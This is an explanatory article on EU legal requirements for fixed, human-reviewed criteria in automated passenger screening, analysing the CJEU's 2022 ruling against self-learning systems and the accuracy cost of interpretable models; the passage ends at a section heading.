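# Legal Mandates for Fixed, Non-Learning Decision Criteria and Their Safety Costs

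## What it means to fix a decision system's criteria

Some laws and court rulings require automated decisions about people to follow criteria that officials set beforehand, and forbid systems that rewrite their own criteria while in use. The leading case is airline passenger screening in the European Union. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send their booking data (the passenger name record, or PNR) to national police units, which screen travellers on flights into and out of the EU for signs of terrorism or serious crime. The units may check the records against databases of wanted people and against "pre-determined criteria". In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this phrase rules out artificial intelligence that changes its own criteria, or their weights, without human review. A law can fix several different things about a decision system, and whether such a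 ban reduces safety depends on which of them it fixes.

### A rule and a model

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviews the directive's first two years, gives an example of a pre-determined criterion that covers passengers who fly a route drug traffickers often use, bought their ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. National authorities reported other indicators to the Commission, such as luggage that does not fit the length of the stay, or a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose. Officials draw these rules from investigations, intelligence and the passenger data itself. Analysts may notice in old records that traffickers favour a certain route, write a rule around it and test the rule on historical bookings before using it. The rule is still hand-written, because a person chose each condition and decided how the conditions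 combine.

A trained model is instead built from past data. Suppose the police have records of 50,000 past bookings, each noting whether a search found drugs. A developer chooses a form for the model, such as a sum of points. The points attached to each feature of a booking are the model's weights, which start out arbitrary. To train the model, a computer uses it to score the past bookings, measures how far the scores are from the recorded outcomes, adjusts each weight in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this many times. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards points out in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023) that this procedure finds correlations, not causes, and may produce combinations no officer would think of. Her invented example combines late booking with frequent trips to the airport toilet.

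The last part is a threshold, the score at which the system flags someone. People usually choose it, even when a computer chose every weight. Say training gives an unusual route 4 points, cash payment 3 and a late booking 2, and officials set the threshold at 6. A traveller who pays cash for an unusual route but books months ahead scores 7, so the model flags them. The Commission's rule does not, because they did not book late. A traveller who books late and pays cash for an ordinary route scores 5, so neither the model nor the rule flags them. Lowering the threshold to 5 would flag that traveller, along with every holidaymaker who booked late and paid cash for innocent reasons.

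Working systems often mix the two approaches. US Customs and Border Protection has 64 passport models, according to documents that FedScoop reported on. Each combines logistic regression (a points score converted into a probability) with conditional probabilities, date ranges and association rules. The only indicators are the passport's number, issue date and issuing country, and the holder's date of birth. In 2018 Biometric Update reported on American plans to supplement another passenger-screening system's rules engine with machine-learning models that would assess risk in real time.

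### Five properties that a mandate may require

The most literal requirement is that criteria be *set in advance*, meaning that the criteria and their weights exist before the case arrives. This requirement is weak on its own, because a model that updates its weights every night still decides each day's cases with weights set beforehand. It constrains such a model only when the law also restricts how the weights may change, as the CJEU did by objecting to change "without human intervention or review".

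A system is *frozen in use* if processing cases does not alter it. It can still be updated if people test and approve each change before it takes effect, whereas a self-learning model changes without that approval. A unit that approved a new version every week would therefore still be using a frozen model, which is permitted. The passenger data directive requires regular review of the criteria, and the CJEU expects police units to update them as criminal methods shift and to use experience to cut false alarms. In *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, the CJEU judge François Biltgen (2024) lists a similar condition from the Court's 2020 ruling on phone and internet records, which requires authorities to regularly re-examine their models and criteria to keep them reliable and up to date.

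Some readers take the law to require criteria written by people. Kuşkonmaz (2026), in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*, reads "pre-determined" as meaning coded rules designed by a human agent, as opposed to self-learning algorithms. This contrast leaves out the many models whose weights are learned from data and then never change. No person wrote their criteria, but they do not learn in use either. The CJEU's sentence on self-learning systems does not describe such models, though Gerards finds the passage ambiguous and thinks the Court would accept trained models only on very strict conditions.

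*Interpretable* is the hardest of the five to define. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, separate models that are transparent by design from post-hoc explanations, which approximate a complex model after training and may misdescribe how it reached a result. They also distinguish three senses of "transparent". A person can work through every step of a small decision tree (simulatability). In a logistic regression, a person can read what each weight contributes, even if the whole model is too long to hold in mind (decomposability). With k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by the most similar past ones, a person can understand the procedure (algorithmic transparency). All the methods they compare learn from data, so a model need not be hand-written to be interpretable. Hand-written rules can also be hard to interpret, since an agency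 with two thousand of them may have a system that nobody can follow.

Criteria that the agency can read are not necessarily open to travellers. A spokesperson told FedScoop that explaining how Customs and Border Protection builds and trains its models would help adversaries evade them. That objection would apply equally to the index card.

Finally, a system is *deterministic* if the same input always gives the same result. Regulators sometimes treat this as part of being frozen. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper on medical software from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls an algorithm "locked" if it returns the same result for the same input and does not change with use. These conditions are separate, since a model that updates overnight can be deterministic between updates,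 while a frozen model that picks its output partly at random is not deterministic. The FDA's examples of locked algorithms range from static look-up tables to complex classifiers, so a locked algorithm's reasoning may still be impossible to follow.

Six systems, including boosted trees, a neural network and a language model, show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. Boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees, often hundreds, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The model adds up their results. A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and can have thousands to billions of weights. A language model is a neural network that continues the text it is given. That text, including any instructions, is called the prompt.

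| System | Set in advance | Frozen in use | Written by people | Interpretable | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Yes | Yes, until officials revise it | Yes | Yes, if short | Yes |
| Points score fitted to data, then frozen | Yes | Yes | No (people choose the features, data set the points) | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen boosted trees | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Frozen neural network | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, bar small numerical differences |
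| Model that updates itself daily | Only until the next update | No | No | Depends on its form | Between updates only |
| Language model with frozen weights and a changing prompt | Weights yes, prompt no | Weights yes, behaviour no | Weights no, instructions often | No | Usually not |

A ban on self-learning, read literally, permits a frozen neural network whose reasoning no one can trace by hand, but forbids a points score that adjusts itself overnight, even if an officer could print and read the new weights each morning. The ban is therefore a poor safeguard against opacity, since it catches some systems it need not and misses others it should catch. It is well suited to preventing criteria from drifting with nobody answerable for them. However, even when a language model's weights are fixed, a new instruction or an added document can change the criteria it effectively applies from one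 case to the next.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose a system screens 10,000 passengers for drugs, and 20 are carrying them. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that really are what the system looks for, is 0.2%. The system flags 110 people, 15 of them smugglers. The other 95 are *false positives*, cases wrongly flagged, and the five smugglers it misses are *false negatives*. *Recall*, the share of real cases that the system flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

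Those 95 false positives are less than 1% of the innocent passengers but 86% of the flags, because smugglers are rare. If the base rate were 2% and the error rates stayed the same, the system would flag 150 smugglers and about 93 other people, so most flags would be correct. Gerards lists the base rate problem first among the drawbacks of machine learning in passenger screening, but it applies equally to hand-written rules.

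The real figures are similar to the invented ones. According to the European Commission, automated processing in 2019 flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units collected, and the units passed on 0.11% after human review. Reviewers dropped roughly four flags in five. These percentages combine database matches (such as a traveller who shares a name with a wanted person) with hits on pre-determined criteria, so they do not measure how well the hand-written rules perform. A passenger whose flag survived review is also not a proven offender. Recall cannot be calculated from these figures because it requires a count of the offenders the screening missed.

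Recall and false positives both change with the threshold, which makes it awkward to compare two models. Researchers often use *AUC* (short for "area under the curve") instead. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random real case above a random other case. Suppose two smugglers score 9 and 5, and five innocent travellers score 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1. That makes ten pairs of one smuggler and one innocent traveller. The smuggler scores higher in every pair except the 5 against the 7, so the AUC is 0.9. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing models, but a model with an AUC of 0.9 can still flag mostly innocent people at the airport.

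### How EU courts weigh a limit on rights

EU courts consider a system's error counts when they test proportionality, as they do for any measure that limits a fundamental right such as privacy or data protection. A law must provide for the limit and leave the core of the right intact. The measure must also have a *legitimate aim*, and in the passenger data case fighting terrorism and serious crime clearly qualified. It must be *suitable*, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim. The CJEU found that the many false positives weakened the case for screening but did not defeat it, since the system had identified some dangerous travellers. It added that suitability essentially depends on staff properly checking the hits. The intrusion must also be limited to what is strictly *necessary*, which in practice requires clear and precise rules about whose data the state may use, when and for what.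 Finally, the court *balances* the seriousness of the intrusion against the importance of the aim. On that ground the CJEU held that fighting serious crime can justify passenger screening but fighting ordinary crime cannot.

The CJEU applied this test to the screening system as a whole but not to the ban on self-learning, which it took from the directive's wording and supported with a concern for effective judicial review. The two paragraphs that set out the ban contain no estimate of how many more offenders might be missed, or innocent people stopped, because of it.

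### Three costs to measure

Making that estimate requires examining each property separately. Setting criteria in advance and making them deterministic barely reduces a scoring model's accuracy, because frozen weights already return the same score for the same input. Each of the other three properties can reduce accuracy, and comparing pairs of systems from the table isolates their effects fairly well.

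The performance lost to interpretability is the gap between a points score and boosted trees when both are trained on the same data and frozen. The performance lost to human authorship is the gap between a hand-written rule and a points score when both are frozen and readable by a person. The performance lost to freezing is the gap that opens over months or years between a frozen model and the same model kept up to date. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* uses the term "update problem" for the regulator's choice between authorising only the version a company submitted and authorising one that keeps learning. Hand-written rules also lose performance when frozen. The Commission notes that police units must quickly spot when criminals change their routes and adapt the criteria. Reviewed updates may recover much of the loss from freezing, depending on how fast the world changes and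 how slow the reviewers are.

A study that compares a hand-written rule with a self-updating neural network measures all three safety costs together. It may find a large gap, but a legislator could not tell from it which requirement to relax.

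## The EU court ruling against self-learning passenger screening

The ruling came out of a Belgian lawsuit filed in July 2017, when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits humains, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the 2016 law implementing the passenger data directive. According to the CJEU's digest of the case, the association objected to how much the records contain and to the state collecting them from everyone. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023) lists the seat, luggage weight, payment details, frequent flyer status and meal requests among the things a record can hold besides the itinerary. The Belgian court sent ten questions to the CJEU in 2019. In its answer on 21 June 2022, the CJEU upheld the directive, but only by reading many restrictions into it, including the limit on self-learning systems.

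### An automated hit, then a human check

Before a flight lands or takes off, an automated system screens passengers against databases and pre-determined criteria. An officer then reviews each match "by non-automated means" and decides case by case whether to send it to the police or another competent authority. That authority may not take a decision that seriously affects the passenger solely because of the automated match.

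The judges set strict requirements for the officer's review because most hits are false alarms. Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the unit needs objective criteria for deciding whether a flagged passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated screening discriminated. An officer who finds no reasonable suspicion must not pass the hit on. The unit must document the whole process, including the officer's review. If the officer and the computer reach different results, the receiving authority must prefer the officer's.

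Database hits and criteria hits need different checks. An officer can usually settle a database hit by comparing the passenger's passport and date of birth with the wanted person's entry. A criteria hit may concern someone the police have never heard of, so the officer has to judge whether the booking itself is suspicious, which is hard without knowing which features triggered the hit. Opaque software is therefore mainly a problem for the criteria. The Court limited databases separately, allowing only lists of people or objects that the authorities are looking for, because mining wider collections could produce a detailed profile of anyone who travels by air.

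### From "models and criteria" to a limit on self-learning

The Court had ruled on automated screening twice before and had not singled out machine learning either time. The first ruling was the CJEU's *Opinion of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 26 July 2017* (2017), usually called Opinion 1/15, on a draft agreement to send European passenger records to Canada. Canadian authorities were to analyse the records before passengers arrived, using what the CJEU's press release calls "pre-established models and criteria". The Court found that this analysis could reveal new information about passengers' private lives. According to Mondaq's *CJEU has released opinion on EU-Canada Passenger Name Record Agreement*, the criteria had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. These conditions concern how a model performs, so an authority could in principle meet them with a model fitted to data.

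In *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020), a challenge by campaign groups to French and Belgian laws, the Court considered, among other questions, whether a state could run automated analysis over every user's phone and internet records. It called this a particularly serious interference with privacy, data protection and freedom of expression (paragraphs 172 to 182, summarised by Biltgen). A state may do it only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only for a strictly limited period. A court, or an independent body whose decisions bind the government, must be able to review the authorisation. The models and criteria must again be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and the authorities must keep them up to date. A person must re-examine every positive result before it can adversely affect anyone. None of the conditions in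 Biltgen's summary concerns self-learning.

In the passenger data case, the limit on self-learning first appeared in the opinion of Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, an independent adviser who proposed an answer before the judges decided. The CJEU's January press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-817/19* (2022), reported his view that generalised automated processing of passenger records was compatible with privacy and data protection rights. Point 228 of the opinion qualified that approval. *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance* summarises it as saying that "(at least some)" machine-learning systems should not supply pre-determined criteria, because they lack transparency. Five months later the judges cited point 228 for both the exclusion of self-learning systems and the opacity of artificial intelligence, but they based the exclusion mainly on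 a new ground, the word "pre-determined".

### Three arguments in two paragraphs

The Court sets out the limit in paragraphs 194 and 195 of the judgment. In paragraph 194, it argues from wording that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria or their weights, "without human intervention or review". Taken alone, this argument applies to systems that learn while in use, so it excludes the self-adjusting points score from the previous section but not the frozen neural network.

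The phrase about human involvement is ambiguous. *Protection of personal data* (2024), the CJEU's fact sheet on its case law, gives it as "without human intervention and review". Suppose an engineer starts a retraining run every Monday and puts the new weights into use without anyone reviewing them. This system is lawful if the ban covers only systems that change with neither intervention nor review, and unlawful if both are required. The judgment prevails over the fact sheet, but French was the language of the case, so the English "and" cannot settle the question. The stricter reading fits the rest of the judgment better, because the Court also requires units to review their criteria regularly, and a unit that never looks at the new weights has not done so.

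In paragraph 195 the Court adds that self-learning technology could make the officer's review of each hit redundant, along with the legal monitoring that the directive requires, because it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a hit. An officer who cannot understand the reason has little to review, but that problem is just as bad with a frozen neural network as with one that updates itself. Learning in use does matter for the monitoring. The unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority may inspect the criteria, and an inspector who approved them in March would know little about a system whose criteria had changed by June. The unit could largely solve this by keeping a copy of every version and notifying the inspectors of each change.

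In the same paragraph, the court also relies on Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy before a court. If nobody can explain why the system flagged a passenger, the passenger cannot properly contest the result, especially on the ground that the system discriminates. This argument, too, is almost entirely about opacity. A system that keeps learning while in use adds a problem of evidence, because a judge who hears the case a year later has to examine the criteria as they stood on the day of the flight. An archive of old versions would solve that problem, but it would not help a judge understand a neural network.

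Hand-written rules have to meet the same standard. Under paragraph 210, the authorities must ensure that passengers understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, although they need not disclose the criteria at that stage. Once a case begins, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs operate, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. Kuşkonmaz traces these duties to two earlier rulings, one on a refused visa and one on a refusal to let an EU citizen enter another member state. In Kuşkonmaz's view, they require the authorities to explain how the system reached the particular result, not just how it works in general. Secret rules can be as hard for a passenger to challenge as a neural network, and Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023) describes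 the same difficulty for border decisions based on pre-determined criteria and for those based on AI.

A change in the law would affect the three arguments differently. The EU's legislators could remove the argument from wording by deleting "pre-determined" from the directive, but they could not remove the argument from Article 47, because a directive has to comply with the Charter. If they dropped the directive's requirement of human review, they would probably lose in court, because the Court had treated human re-examination in *La Quadrature du Net* as a condition for any automated analysis to be proportionate. A new directive that explicitly allowed self-updating models would therefore still have to deal with opacity, but it might succeed if it allowed only readable ones.

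### What the criteria must contain and how they must change

Paragraphs 196 to 201 set out the requirements for lawful criteria. A unit may not base them on ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, health, sexual orientation or several other protected characteristics. The Court extended this to indirect discrimination, so a neutrally worded criterion is also unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Thönnes and the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula give the example of a traveller's address, which can stand in for religion or ethnic origin (*Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). The criteria must also target people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime.

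Units must weigh "exonerating" circumstances as well as incriminating ones. A points score can do this by giving some features negative points. If an unusual route earns 4 points and a return ticket booked with three children earns minus 5, the family is not flagged. A hand-written rule needs an explicit exception for each innocent pattern, which its author has to think of in advance. This makes the requirement somewhat easier to meet with a fitted model than with the short rules that the Commission gave as examples.

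Paragraph 199 is the strongest support for the view that people must write the criteria, though it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Because criteria built on protected characteristics risk discrimination, the Court pointed the authorities to passengers' actual conduct in preparing and making a trip. Officials may consider conduct that might suggest involvement in crime in light of "the findings of and experience acquired by the competent authorities". But the Court wrote that authorities "can" consider such conduct "inter alia", which permits this without excluding other approaches. "Findings" could also easily include the result of a statistical analysis that an authority ran on its own records. Gerards thinks the Court has in effect handed the algorithm's job to people, and objects that officials also think in stereotypes, so one risk of discrimination replaces another. Gerards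 also doubts that profiling by people would produce fewer false positives or be more transparent.

Paragraph 201 requires units to keep reviewing and updating the criteria, so the criteria cannot be permanently fixed. The Court set no interval for the reviews. It ties this duty to strict necessity, the test the whole system must pass, so a unit that ignored years of evidence that a criterion flagged innocent people would have trouble defending that criterion. The directive also lets units analyse passenger data to update the criteria, as Kuşkonmaz notes. In practice, officers check hits, the unit records which were wrong, and analysts use those records to adjust the criteria, which then apply to new passengers. In machine-learning terms, this is retraining on labelled data. Paragraph 194 rules out doing it without human involvement.

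### Three readings and two test cases

Scholars disagree about how far the limit extends. Kuşkonmaz calls it a "de facto ban" on machine learning, to the extent that such systems do not secure the right to an effective remedy. Gerards expects the Court to accept trained models only on strict conditions, and thinks it wants people to set the criteria or at least to apply or check them. On a narrow reading, the Court banned only unreviewed self-modification. The legal researcher Christian Thönnes (2022) comes close to this in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. He argues that the Court prohibited self-learning algorithms that change their criteria without human involvement, "and/or" those that are too opaque for an effective remedy, and disputes the popular account that it prohibited all self-learning algorithms for surveillance. He warns that security agencies could get around the prohibition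 by choosing "the right AI systems", such as ones in which people intervene during learning, or future ones that give satisfactory reasons for their results.

The two conditions matter a great deal when the model is frozen. The points score from the previous section uses weights that a computer fitted to 50,000 past bookings and that nobody has changed since. It does not modify itself, an officer can see which features produced a hit, and a judge can examine the weights. It therefore satisfies the narrow reading and Thönnes's condition on opacity. Gerards would presumably accept it if people had checked it for proxies and built safeguards against discrimination into the training. Kuşkonmaz is more sceptical, arguing in reply to Thönnes that fixing a model's features before training does not make the result a set of pre-determined rules, and that classifying any system requires technical details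 of how it decides.

Paragraph 194 would still not cover a frozen neural network used in place of the points score, because the network does not learn in use. Paragraph 195 is a serious obstacle, however, since neither the officer nor the judge could tell why the network flagged someone. On the narrowest reading, the unit may use it anyway, because paragraph 195 only gives further reasons for a ban that covers self-learning systems. The wording permits this, as the paragraph opens by referring to the use of "such technology", meaning the self-learning kind. But the objection about remedies rests on the Charter and does not depend on whether the weights change, so a court that applied its reasoning consistently would have to extend it to the frozen network. *Court ruling on passenger data*, a press release issued on the day of the ruling by Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament,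 similarly describes a ban on "black box" machine learning.

The other test case is a pattern that machine learning finds and officials then adopt. Suppose a model trained on old bookings shows that smugglers often book within two days of departure, check in one bag and return within 72 hours. Analysts test the pattern on other records, decide that it makes sense, and write it into the unit's rulebook. The rule is fixed, readable and approved by people, and it may well count as a "finding" under paragraph 199. The narrow reading clearly allows it. Gerards writes that a correlation discovered this way could still provide a pre-determined criterion. On Kuşkonmaz's account of the judgment, developing pre-determined rules does not rest "merely" on finding initial patterns in data, which seems to leave room for patterns that officials go on to examine.

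Before the ruling, research, policy papers and a German civil liberties group, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, generally discussed the criteria as a likely product of self-learning algorithms, according to Thönnes (2021). *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* similarly describes the directive as using "dynamic" algorithms or pre-established models of behaviour. If the Court had wanted to rule out criteria produced by self-learning algorithms altogether, it could have ruled on how units may discover patterns, but its wording concerns how the criteria may change.

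| Reading | Frozen points score fitted to data | Frozen neural network | Pattern found by machine learning, then adopted by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| De facto ban (Kuşkonmaz) | Doubtful, depends on technical details | No | Probably, if officials examine it |
| Strict conditions (Gerards) | Yes, with human checks and safeguards against discrimination | Very hard to justify | Yes, with the same checks |
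| Ban on unreviewed self-modification or opacity (Thönnes) | Yes | No, unless it can give adequate reasons | Yes |
| Ban on unreviewed self-modification only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The weak point of the last column is that officials' approval can be a formality. Boosted trees are in effect a long list of small rules, so a unit could have an official sign off on all 500 trees and claim that people had adopted the criteria, though the model would be as opaque as before. The Court did not say how thorough a review must be, and Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officers facing thousands of false matches can engage meaningfully with the system's output. A rule probably has to be short, or at least part of a short list, for officials to understand what they are adopting.

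The best reading lies between the second and third rows of the table. A broad ban has some support in the judgment, since the Court put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two were the same, and described opacity as characteristic of artificial intelligence in general. But the Court defined the excluded systems by their ability to change without people. According to Biltgen, it also referred elsewhere to "pre-determined models or criteria", echoing the wording of 2017 and 2020, and a frozen classifier is a pre-determined model in the ordinary sense. Kuşkonmaz further argues that automated systems are by nature continuously fed with new data, so their rules always change, but this is true only of some systems and not of frozen ones. Kuşkonmaz also considers it reasonable to assume that passenger data are too varied and complex for interpretable models to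 work in general, though only tests on data could show whether this holds.

Kuşkonmaz may still be right about the practical effect. Explanations that satisfy computer scientists may not satisfy a judge, and few police units could confidently do the case-by-case technical analysis needed to find the "right AI". A cautious legal adviser would probably tell a unit to avoid trained models entirely, including the readable ones that the judgment appears to allow.

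### After the judgment

The case returned to Belgium's Constitutional Court, which annulled parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. Thönnes had predicted long litigation because most national laws plainly conflicted with some of the new requirements. He pointed to three German cases that an administrative court in Wiesbaden had already referred to the EU court.

Kuşkonmaz describes an early debate among governments that was mostly about which flights a state may cover. The Court had ruled that a state may screen all flights within the EU only under a genuine terrorist threat, and must otherwise select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. In the Council, where the member states' governments meet, French officials suggested that units could collect all the data and process only the data from selected flights. German officials replied that this would itself be indiscriminate processing.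 In December 2024 the EU adopted two regulations on how airlines collect and transmit advance passenger information, the identity and passport data gathered at check-in. The regulations leave the directive's rules on pre-determined criteria in place.

The next large test is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which the EU scheduled for launch in the last quarter of 2026. Travellers who do not need a visa will have to apply online before their trip, and an algorithm will compare each application with risk indicators for security, irregular migration and epidemics. An indicator can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The ETIAS law requires a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, to define the indicators, assess them in advance, evaluate them afterwards and revise them. This process resembles the reviewed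 updating in paragraph 201, and it would let officials use patterns that a model had found.

Outsiders have had little chance to see how ETIAS works. Kuşkonmaz reports that three researchers, Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska, asked EU agencies about the risk indicators. Only Frontex answered, and it denied that ETIAS was an AI system. If Frontex is right, the limit on self-learning does not apply to ETIAS. Kuşkonmaz argues that the system would still have to meet the Court's requirements for criteria that do not learn, and Thönnes and Vavoula also think that the standards carry over to other tools that search large pools of data for threats. The Court accepted passenger screening only against terrorism and serious crime, but an ETIAS indicator can also flag people as migration risks when they are not suspected of any offence.

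## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

Kuşkonmaz assumes that interpretable models cannot in general handle passenger data. Outsiders cannot test this because governments do not publish passenger records. But researchers have compared interpretable and black-box models on several hundred other tables, on subjects such as loan defaults, house prices and company bankruptcies. Booking records fit the same format, with one row per traveller and one column per feature. On tables like these, the best interpretable models are usually less accurate than the best black-box models, mostly by a small margin. The margin varies a lot between datasets, and a new kind of black-box model has widened it in the past two years.

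### How a readable model reaches its result

A *sparse decision tree* sorts travellers with a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they paid cash and, if so, whether they booked less than two days ahead. Each chain of answers leads to a group of past travellers, and the model's prediction for a new traveller is the share of that group who turned out to be smugglers, say 3 in 150. The usual training method picks the question that best separates smugglers from everyone else, then the best follow-up for each answer. It never reconsiders an earlier choice, so a poor first question can produce a large, unwieldy tree. Billa and colleagues also tested a newer method, the generalized optimal sparse decision tree, which searches for the provably best small tree.

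A points score adds up fixed amounts, so paying in cash adds 3 points for everyone. If the score also counts the days between booking and departure, going from day 1 to day 2 changes it as much as going from day 101 to day 102, which is rarely realistic.

A *generalized additive model* replaces each fixed amount with a curve. Booking on the day of departure might earn 3 points, booking two days ahead 1.5, and anything beyond a week nothing. Each feature still makes its own separate contribution, and the model adds the contributions up:

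score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here b is a baseline, f₁ is the curve for feature x₁, and so on. For a yes-or-no question, a standard formula converts the score into a probability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, treats points scores as a kind of linear model and linear models as a kind of additive model. An additive model can therefore always fit its training data at least as well as a points score, but it will not always do better on new cases.

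A basic additive model cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. For example, paying cash may mean little on a route where few passengers have a bank card and a lot on a route where almost everyone pays online. To capture this, developers add *pairwise terms*, each of which assigns points to every combination of two features' values.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, works through an example with the passengers of the *Titanic*. The model has a baseline and three pairwise maps. For one passenger, the baseline is −0.010, the map of sex and ticket class adds 0.005, the map of age and ticket class adds −2.012, and the map of sex and number of siblings or spouses aboard adds 0.097. The total of about −1.92 converts to a 13% chance of survival, and the passenger died. The sum shows that almost the whole score came from age and ticket class.

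The additive model that appears most often in benchmarks is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). It consists of boosted trees that each use only one feature or one chosen pair. After training, the software sums all the trees for a feature into a single curve that a person can look at. Ordinary boosted trees can't be reduced to such curves, because each tree can mix several features.

Pairwise terms can improve accuracy a great deal. In Koike's tests on hourly bicycle rentals, a linear model had a typical error of 142 rentals, an EBM without pairs 100, and an EBM with pairs 49. XGBoost, a popular black-box program for boosted trees, had an error of 41. Commuting probably explains most of the improvement from adding pairs. Eight in the morning is busy on a Tuesday and quiet on a Sunday, and a model that only adds a curve for the hour to a curve for the day cannot represent that.

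Additive models become harder to read as terms are added. By default the EBM software adds up to five pairwise maps per feature, so a model with 20 features may have 20 curves and 100 maps, many of them jagged. Koike doubts that practitioners can check such a model against what they know about the subject, and limits BAM to 15 smooth maps, each with a single peak or dip. On the bicycle data this simpler version had an error of 66, which was lower than the EBM's error without pairwise maps but higher than its error with them. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), another survey, also calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough. An "interpretable" model that nearly matches a black box in a benchmark may therefore well be one with 120 plots to inspect.

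### Why a simple model might lose nothing

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate, which she calls a myth. Her claim is strongest for structured data, where each column already means something, such as age or number of past arrests. With such data, Rudin argues, good algorithms tend to perform about equally well, and analysts gain more from cleaning the data and defining better features than from switching to a complex model. A readable model helps them do that because its mistakes are visible.

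One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, which a computer fitted to data, predicts rearrest about as accurately. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model of pneumonia deaths that had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. Because the model has a visible term for asthma, a doctor can recognise the error and remove the term.

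The observation that simple models do well is older than Rudin's paper. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. The remaining gap of up to a tenth may matter, depending on what the model is for.

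*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr, offers a possible explanation for the pattern. They study the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of models under consideration that belong to this set. If the ratio is large and simple models are scattered more or less at random among the complex ones, the set probably contains at least one simple model.

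The chance that a simple model is nearly as good as the best one depends strongly on the ratio. There are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible points scores with five yes-or-no features, each worth a whole number of points from −3 to 3. If 1 in 10,000 of all possible models is nearly as good as the best, the chance that at least one of these points scores is too is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶⁸⁰⁷, or about 81%. The chance is practically 100% if the ratio is 1 in 1,000, and under 2% if it is 1 in a million.

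Semenova, Harry Chen, Parr and Rudin argued in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023) that noisy data raise the share of candidate models that are about equally good. Noise here means variation in the outcome that the recorded features cannot predict. When there is a lot of it, complex models fit accidents of the training data and do badly on new cases. Analysts notice this and move to simpler families of models, where that share is larger. Whether someone will be arrested again is noisy in this sense, unlike whether a photograph shows a cat.

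The weak point is the assumption about scattering, because simple models all leave out the same things and so are not a random sample. No points score contains an interaction between two features, so if a strong interaction drives the outcome, all 16,807 scores miss it, however many complex models succeed. The bicycle rentals are an example.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and Its Statistical Impacts*, do not define interpretability. They assume that someone has already decided which models are acceptable, and they require training to choose from that list. Learning theory splits a model's avoidable error into two parts. *Approximation error* is how much worse the best model on the list is than the best possible model. *Estimation error* is how much worse the model that training picks is than the best one on the list, because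 the training data are limited. Shortening the list never lowers the approximation error and may raise it, but it usually lowers the estimation error.

Suppose that with 500 training cases an unrestricted model has an approximation error of 5% and an estimation error of 6%, for a total of 11%. A readable model has 8% and 2%, so it wins with 10%. With 50,000 cases the estimation errors might shrink tenfold, to 0.6% and 0.2%. Now the unrestricted model has a total of 5.6% and the readable one 8.2%. (The numbers are invented, but estimation error often does shrink with the square root of the number of cases.)

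On this account, Rudin may be right about many datasets even though the constraint reduces accuracy considerably on others. When there are few informative cases, the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly and may even improve it. The loss becomes large as data accumulate if the list leaves out something important. In passenger screening, a police unit processes millions of travellers but confirms few smugglers, and a booking reveals little about what is in a suitcase. Both facts should favour simple models, though this is a guess until somebody tests it on real passenger records.

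### What the benchmarks found

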